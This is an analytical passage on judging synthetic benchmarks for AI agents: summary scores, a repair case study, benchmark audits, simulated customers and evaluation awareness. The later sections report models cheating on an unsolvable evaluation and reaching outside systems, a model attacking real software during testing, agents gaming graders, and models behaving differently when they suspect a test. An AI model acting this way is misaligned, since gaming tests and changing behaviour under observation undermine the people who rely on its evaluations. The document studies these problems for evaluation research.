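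Difficulty scores can also mislead if validity isn't checked, because wrong answer keys can make a test that is too easy look harder. If the keys for about 13% of the generated CondaQA questions were changed to wrong answers, and o3-mini lost the point on each of them, its score would fall from 83.1 to almost exactly the 72.4 it got on the human-written questions. The generated test would then match the human-written one in difficulty for this model but be worse in every other way.

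Gill and colleagues expect that making the questions harder will take repeated rounds of prompting, human review and paid answers, because models can't yet reliably check and answer their own questions. Simply selecting questions that current models fail would be quicker, but they warn that this turns generation into adversarial dataset construction, which can make the text sound artificial and so reduce its fidelity.

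## A repair case, and what an average score would have chosen

In a case study, Wang and colleagues act out how a developer might decide what to repair in a faulty test set and then check whether the repair worked. They report validity, fidelity and diversity at each step, so we can work out what a developer who saw only their average would have done. The developer is imaginary, so the study shows how the scores could guide repairs, but not that they help real teams.

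### Four rare types of attraction

T1 has nine types of attraction, including art, scenic and social. Wang and colleagues made four of them (cultural, culinary, guided and sporting) rare by discarding 90% of the conversations that involved them. In the skewed set, these four together made up 16% of the type labels. Diversity fell from 0.72 in the original T1 to 0.48, and a list of each type's share showed which types were scarce.

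The developer first tries relabelling, which swaps the type named in a customer's request, for example from art attractions to sporting attractions. This is quick and raises the share of the four rare types to 39%. But the assistant's next line may still ask whether the customer prefers museums or concerts, and the tool calls and output may no longer fit the request. The script that built T1 avoids part of this problem because, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe, it fills in the same values in the dialogue and in the reference code.

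The developer then generates new conversations with NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer*, a tool that draws some values from a list and has a language model write text to match them. Given the type "sporting", the model writes both the request and a fitting reply, such as a question about basketball or baseball. Wang and colleagues tried two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron Nano 9B, and then the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

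The first three columns of scores below are theirs. Each score is the average of that criterion's measures after rescaling to a 0-to-1 scale, a kind of summary they are cautious about. The last three columns combine these scores in different ways. "By measure" weights each criterion by its number of measures for T1 (two for validity, thirteen for fidelity and four for diversity), as a plain average of all nineteen would.

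| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity | Plain mean | Diversity doubled | By measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, unrepaired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.827 | 0.740 | 0.891 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.873 |
| NeMo with Llama | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.787 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| NeMo with Nemotron | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.895 |

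### The average picks the right set, eventually

GPT-4o-mini's set comes first under all three weightings, which is a point in favour of a single score. It would also come first under any other weighting that weights diversity at 22% or more. It matches or beats the other two NeMo sets on every criterion, and trails the relabelled set only by 0.01 on fidelity.

The developer tried GPT-4o-mini last. On the plain mean, the three earlier repairs all score below the unrepaired data. A developer who tracked only that number would have concluded that all three had made the test worse, and might well have gone back to the skewed set before trying GPT-4o-mini.

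The skewed set scores so well because it gets full marks for fidelity and validity almost automatically. Its fidelity of exactly 1.00 suggests that Wang and colleagues used the skewed set itself as the real data. If so, adding cultural attractions, which is the purpose of the repair, lowers fidelity. Its validity is 1.00 because, according to the guide to their code, they built the case study on conversations that had already passed an LLM judge. Even with a diversity of 0, the skewed set would have a plain mean of 0.667.

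A developer who wants more variety might reasonably double the weight on diversity. This moves the skewed set from second place to last, but it also moves the relabelled set up to second, although nearly a fifth of that set is invalid. Weighting by measure has the opposite effect. It gives fidelity 68% of the weight and brings the unrepaired data within 0.004 of the best repair.

Rescaling even one criterion can change which set ranks second. The original T1 scores only 0.72 on diversity, so a perfect repair would seem mediocre on that criterion. Dividing each diversity score by 0.72 brings the plain means to 0.891 for the relabelled set and 0.889 for the skewed set, which moves the relabelled set into second place ahead of the skewed one.

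### What to repair next

The plain means of the relabelled, Llama and Nemotron sets are within 0.02 of one another, but the sets need different repairs. In the relabelled set, the developer should correct the replies and reference calls or delete the conversations that no longer make sense. The Llama and Nemotron sets have sound keys but don't resemble the real data closely enough, so the developer should change the prompt or the model. Wang and colleagues changed the model, and fidelity rose to 0.94, from 0.71 with Llama and 0.79 with Nemotron.

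The relabelling fault may be worse than it looks from a validity of 0.82. The published percentages fit a skewed set with about 90 type labels and a relabelled set with 127. If the extra labels belong to edited copies and the original conversations are all still valid, roughly 60% of the edited copies are faulty.

This diagnosis requires measuring validity. The abstract of *ESDAE*, SynAE's predecessor, mentions only fidelity and diversity. Those two scores average 0.80 for the relabelled set and 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini's set. Since relabelling is much cheaper, many developers would have chosen it and shipped a test with broken items.

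Each of the three scores is also an average, so it leaves out detail. Llama's set has a higher diversity score than Nemotron's, 0.67 against 0.61, but the four rare types make up only 31% of its labels, compared with 36% of Nemotron's. The share of art, which was already common, grew from 17% to 27% in Llama's set. A developer who wants to cover the rare types would do better to check each type's share than to rely on the diversity score.

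The case study doesn't report whether agents' success rates on the repaired sets match their rates on the original T1, which would be the most useful check on the repair. Fidelity includes a comparison of agents' results, but Wang and colleagues don't publish it separately for these sets. The case also rests on one rather narrow dataset. T1 has 15 training templates for attractions, and one setting in SynAE's code fills each template 15 times, which gives 225 conversations, the number Wang and colleagues use. If that is how they made their "real" data, GPT-4o-mini had only 15 basic conversations to imitate.

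### Thresholds and other alternatives to the mean

Wang and colleagues also sort the scores into bands. A score is strong if it is within 5% of the original T1's and poor if it is at least 15% lower. Only GPT-4o-mini's set has no poor score, so rejecting every set with a poor score leaves the same winner as the mean. The skewed set fails on diversity, the relabelled set on validity and the other two on fidelity, so the developer can see why each was rejected.

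*Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) develops this idea into a full method for ranking generators. The method scores generated data on four properties, two for how useful the data is for training a classifier and two for how closely it resembles real data. Each score must clear a threshold after a deduction for uncertainty. Generators that fail fewer thresholds rank higher, and ties are broken by how often one generator dominates another in simulated draws of their scores. In a test on molecule generators, one version of a model called S4DD had good average ranks but failed some thresholds, while two other versions passed them all.

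Simionescu and Costa also report a summary score, the lower of two averages, one for usefulness and one for resemblance. This limits how far a strength in one can hide a weakness in the other. Applying a similar rule to the case study would mean taking the lowest of the three scores, which puts the skewed set last at 0.48 and GPT-4o-mini's set first at 0.70. This is a better single number than the mean here, but it also depends on how the scores are scaled. Diversity is the lowest score in every set, so the rule ranks the sets by diversity alone. If each diversity score is divided by T1's 0.72, diversity is the lowest score only in the skewed set, although the first and last places stay the same.

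Some developers of similar tools don't combine scores. The generator in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) includes a judge that gives each conversation eight scores from 1 to 10. One is for achieving the user's goal and another is for inventing tool calls, so a developer can reject a conversation that reaches the goal by calling a tool that doesn't exist.

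### Summary scores in other tools

Summary scores are common for synthetic tables and databases. Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi (2026), in *Beyond Marginals*, combine six scores for databases made of linked tables, with weights they call heuristic. On an online-shopping dataset, the generators ClavaDDPM and RSDG got almost the same total, 75.9 and 76.0, but they differed in ways that would matter to most developers. ClavaDDPM was much better at preserving relationships between columns (96.6 against 78.8), while RSDG's data was much better for training a prediction model (79.5 against 50.0).

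The paper's results on Formula 1 racing data have a more basic problem, which is that the published totals don't match the published scores and weights. The totals are 87.0 for ClavaDDPM, 80.9 for a third generator called RC-TGAN and 75.2 for RSDG. Applying the published weights to the six published scores gives 70.2, 71.8 and 72.7, which reverses the order. The totals may include a step that the paper doesn't describe. A reader can notice the discrepancy only because the paper also prints the separate scores.

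NVIDIA's NeMo Safe Synthesizer, a separate tool that makes private versions of existing tables, gives each result a Synthetic Quality Score out of 10. The tool's *Evaluation* documentation page describes the score as an average of five measures of resemblance. The code, documented in *sqs_score*, weights structured columns and text columns by how many there are of each. Suppose a table has nine structured columns, such as city and attraction type, that score 9.5 overall, and one column of conversations that scores 3. The total is (9 × 9.5 + 3)/10 = 8.85, which NVIDIA labels "Excellent", although an agent would be tested on the conversations. NVIDIA's reports also show the separate scores, and the total excludes privacy.

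### When the average and the agents disagree

In the case study, choosing by the mean gives the set that most developers would want. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues was less reassuring. They used NeMo to generate synthetic versions of the full T1 at several temperatures. The table compares two sets that Nemotron generated.

| Measure | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|
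| Validity Rate | 0.764 | 0.820 | 0.5 |
| Key Node Dependency (lower is better) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.1, barely |
| Attribute Match (lower) | 0.903 | 0.806 | 0.5 |
| 3-step planning distance (lower) | 0.551 | 0.482 | 0.5 |
| KNN-Precision | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.5 |
| KNN-Recall | 0.271 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty gap (lower) | 0.129 | 0.323 | 0.1 |
| Ranking agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Vendi Score | 5.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
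| Attribute Diversity | 2.35 | 3.13 | 0.5 |

The set written at 0.5 is better on seven of the ten measures. We can compute an average score by subtracting each distance from 1, dividing the two diversity measures by their values for the real T1, and averaging within each criterion and then across the three. The set written at 0.1 scores 0.61 and the set written at 0.5 scores 0.68, so a developer using the average would choose the set written at 0.5.

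The agents' results favour the first. The difficulty gap is two and a half times as large at 0.5. Agent 3 also falls just behind Agent 2 on that set, although it easily beats Agent 2 on the real tasks, so a developer using that set to choose between them would pick the wrong one.

The change in ranking is less certain than the loss of accuracy. If the margins that Wang and colleagues report beside the success rates are standard deviations between runs, the 2.3-point difference between Agents 2 and 3 would reverse in about one run in 15. But noise can't plausibly explain Agent 3's fall from 96.0% to 29.7%. The average gap understates the problem because it includes Agent 1, which scores 100% on all three sets and so has no error. For the other two agents, the average error is 19 points at 0.1 and 49 points at 0.5.

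These agents are small, and a stronger one might do equally well on both sets. The set written at 0.5 is still the better choice for a developer who mainly wants varied requests and will check the answer keys. It is clearly worse for forecasting success rates, and the developer would learn that from the difficulty gap but not from the average.

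## Evidence from benchmark audits and real use

In the case study, Wang and colleagues created the fault that their imaginary developer had to repair. Published benchmarks contain unintended faults, and real customers do things that simulated customers rarely do. Evidence from benchmark audits and real use is closer to what developers face, but it is harder to interpret because several faults usually occur together.

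### Validity: a good score for doing nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the company's database has ended up in the right state. Some tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse to do. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never replies. As Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out, 38% of the airline tasks are like this, so an agent that returns only empty messages scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

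Zhu, Jin and colleagues (not the OmniSynth group) audited ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, and seven violated outcome validity. The table shows the main faults they measured, plus one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that they repaired.

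| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader also accepts a printout of the whole database as an answer | 40% in total for an agent that exploits both faults |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | 100% without solving a task |
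| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The graders accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a "sleep" command in a log, not for evidence that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

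The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, and they don't measure how many unearned points ordinary agents get. The KernelBench figure is more direct evidence, because it comes from re-examining code that an earlier project had reported. The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks (13/46 = 28%), so it is the agent's true loss in score only if the agent would have solved all 13 on working websites.

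A small share of wrong grades can change a ranking. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and any fix that satisfies a set of tests passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite work in which agents passed without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were wrong. The leading agents' scores are presumably so close that a few undeserved passes reorder them.

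SynAE's validity judge would probably miss every fault in the table, because its only inputs are the task and the reference. For the non-refundable ticket, the reference correctly changes nothing. A set can therefore have a perfect Validity Rate and still reward an agent that does nothing. Running a few trivial agents would reveal this quickly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also recommend writing an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and investigating odd results, such as agents that pass hard tasks but fail easy ones.

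An average could also mislead in their checklist, which has ten checks for task validity. They score each benchmark by the share of applicable checks it passes. If all ten apply, a benchmark that failed only the check on keeping agents away from the answers would score 90%, although an agent might be able to get full marks without doing any of the work.

Impossible tasks can also arise by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

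The audit by Zhu, Jin and colleagues doesn't show how often model-written tests are invalid. They chose benchmarks for their popularity, some of the tasks came from real records, and the maintainers may have fixed the faults since 2025. But most of the faults they found are in the grading and the test environment, which developers also have to build for generated tasks.

### When customers disagree with the grader

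In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who worked through all 165 tasks and rated the agent's performance. The automatic grader passed 63.6% of these conversations. Participants judged about 67% of the conversations it passed to be successful, but also 70.6% of those it failed.

If both percentages count the same ratings as success, the participants judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the grader's 63.6%. But they agreed with the grader on only 53% of individual conversations, while two unrelated sets of grades with these pass rates would agree on 55%. A developer who compared only the overall pass rates would think the grader reflected customers' opinions well.

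The disagreement doesn't prove that the grader is wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent has returned the wrong item, and a customer whose request the agent rightly refused may say that the task failed. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the automatic grade measures little of what customers care about. This is a problem of construct validity, though, and the answer keys could still be correct.

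### Fidelity: simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues also ran 31 language models as simulated customers on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, at rates of up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%.

The simulated customers were more polite and more forthcoming than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included an average of 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers in each message, while people included 2.6. People also complained more openly when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" because the agent rarely has to ask for missing details or calm anyone down.

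This explanation is plausible, but it may not account for the whole gap. The participants were paid to play a customer, and some may have misread their instructions or left out part of the request, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the agent. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about four specialised simulators, attributing their below-human success rates to poor role-playing rather than greater realism. The 77.8% is also the highest of many results, so a typical simulator overstates the success rate by less.

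The study's summary score, the User-Sim Index, averages four measures of behaviour, one of success rates and one of how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues call the index "a summary, not a substitute for its components". GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, for example, had almost the same index (71.2 and 71.1) but different weaknesses. Qwen3-235B was much closer to people in style (60.8 against 31.5), and GPT-4o was closer in how it reacted to problems (72.4 against 56.3).

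They also tried a simple fix, telling GPT-5-mini in its prompt how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration error, which measures the gap between success rates with the simulator and those with people, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Calibration error is much like the difficulty gap, but it averages over groups of tasks instead of over agents. If S_b is the set of tasks in difficulty group b and N is the total number of tasks,

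calibration error = Σ (|S_b|/N) × |success with simulator in b − success with people in b|.

Comparing one batch of human participants with others gave an error of 0.081, so even a perfect simulator would probably not get close to 0. GPT-4o's error was 0.096, although its style was among the least human of the models in the main comparison. An unrealistic simulator might therefore work well for a developer who only wants to forecast success rates.

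### A gap that depends on the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like a small gap.

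The gaps at individual difficulty levels were much larger. On tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

Part of this error probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent could probably solve some tasks in the 0% group occasionally. A fresh set of simulated runs might also have scored above 0 on them. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping tasks by their average difficulty across all the simulators.

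The gap also differed between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average. It succeeded 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the calibration error was 20.3 points, compared with 11.7. Most of the age groups within each dialect had about 40 people. A simulator can therefore represent one group well and another poorly, which a single fidelity score for "real customers" would hide.

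Changing only the simulator also changed the results. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shopping tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the resulting difference for an improvement in the agent.

In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study tested whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. An agent that is unusually good at asking for missing details would probably gain less than other agents from customers who volunteer everything, so the ranking could change.

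### Tests that look like tests to the model

Realism can also matter because a model may behave differently on prompts that look like a test. If it does, its results may not carry over to real use, even if the answer keys are correct.

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a test by asking it directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has 20 yes-or-no questions to add to the end of a transcript, and its score is the share of answers that indicate a test. One question is whether the conversation seems to have emerged naturally, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and reactive follow-ups. Simulated customers who write long, polite messages lack these features, so they may well reveal to the model that it is being tested.

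Another method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters scored 0.598, so the model's activity contains information beyond these obvious signs.

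Embedding similarity can miss such cues because it combines every difference between two texts into one distance. In the earlier example with 384 dimensions, shifting the synthetic points by 6 in one dimension increased typical distances by only about 2%. But a classifier that labeled every point above 3 in that dimension as synthetic would be right 99.9% of the time. A model may likewise rely on a small but consistent difference, such as every request being a complete sentence. It can also use cues outside the requests, such as a customer database with only six people, which request embeddings don't cover.

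A developer who wants synthetic requests to pass for real ones could train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds on requests it hasn't seen, the synthetic requests differ consistently from the real ones, even when KNN-Precision is high. This doesn't show that the model being tested uses the same difference.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) took 371 role-playing prompts that could lead a model to deceive someone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times to sound like ordinary use, and the researchers kept the version that a probe scored as most realistic, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. They checked by hand that the rewrites kept the original intent, rather than using embedding similarity, which they considered unreliable for such prompts.

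Six models then answered both versions. When the prompt looked real, honest answers rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points, refusals rose by 12.8 and deceptive answers fell by 25.5. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

The result is weak evidence about recognition, because the rewriting may also have changed the task. In one example, the original prompt has the model play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague named Emily. In the rewrite, the user asks for advice on how to damage Emily's reputation. A model could reasonably treat playing a liar in a story differently from helping someone lie, without suspecting a test in either case. The rewrites also weren't very convincing, since they raised the share of prompts that the probe rated as real use only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

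One model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed no significant change. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't recognise tests, but a model that recognised every test and behaved the same anyway would give the same result. Their summary measure, awareness elasticity, has a related problem, because opposite changes cancel out. It scores a change from deceptive to honest as +1 and the reverse as −1, averages over all prompts and divides by a constant. If 37 answers changed in each direction, the score would be 0, although about a fifth of the 371 answers had changed.

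cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates noticing a test from acting differently because of it. In Anthropic's own audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that a sense of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

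A model's stated beliefs may not explain its behaviour either. In July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

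All of this evidence concerns honesty and safety, where a model might have a reason to act differently under observation. A travel assistant has no obvious reason to filter flights differently in a test, so whether a model recognizes a test probably matters less for ordinary tests of ability.

### Diversity: failures that generated tests missed

Of the three criteria, diversity has the thinnest evidence, at least on how many failures in real use a generated test would have missed, which is the question that matters most to developers. Among the sources discussed here, Pan and colleagues come closest to answering it. Seven of the 20 teams they interviewed reported that their evaluations didn't cover everything they needed to test, so they relied on expert review while building test sets from scratch. But Pan and colleagues don't report how many failures got through or whether generated tests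 would have caught them.

hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) offers a practitioner's opinion that synthetic data may be unreliable for specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, languages with little training data, and underrepresented groups of users. It gives no data, though the last item fits the dialect results of Seshadri and colleagues.

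A proper count would also require deciding whether to count individual failures or the kinds of request that fail. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in a month, 90 times on two common kinds of request and ten times on ten different rare ones. A generated test with only the two common kinds covers 90% of the failures but only two of the 12 kinds. The share of failures covered matters more for forecasting performance, and the share of kinds matters more for finding weaknesses.

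Production records don't contain every failure either. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues have experts review the answers that a model judge is unsure about, plus a random sample of the rest. If one confident answer in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 500 confident answers has a 61% chance of containing no wrong ones. Other failures take a long time to appear. The mistakes of one AI agent used in insurance are discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

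### Mixed causes and unpublished records

When a generated test misses a real failure, the cause is often unclear. Suppose an agent gives an angry customer a refund that the rules forbid, and the developer had tested it only on polite requests. The developer could call this a lack of diversity, because the test had no angry customers, or a lack of fidelity, because its customers were less angry than real ones. If the answer key had also allowed the refund, the test would have missed the failure even with an angry customer in it.

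The gap between people and simulators on τ-bench, up to 14 points in success rate, also depends partly on a grading fault, and the published totals don't show how much. Based on the percentages of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, about 26 of the 165 tasks (16%) are impossible, and an agent passes them by changing nothing. A simulated customer who politely accepts a refusal makes these tasks easy to pass, while a persistent person may push the agent into a forbidden change. A person who gives up early also makes them easier to pass, because the agent then passes without having understood the rules.

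Records from real use could help to separate these causes, but companies rarely publish them. Pan and colleagues had to anonymise even their interviews. The teams they interviewed tend to start with a small set of questions and answers, then add to it from users' conversations. Comparing such a set with last year's failures would show good coverage, because the team had added those failures after they happened. To measure what the original test missed, a company would have to keep the pre-release version and compare it with later failures.
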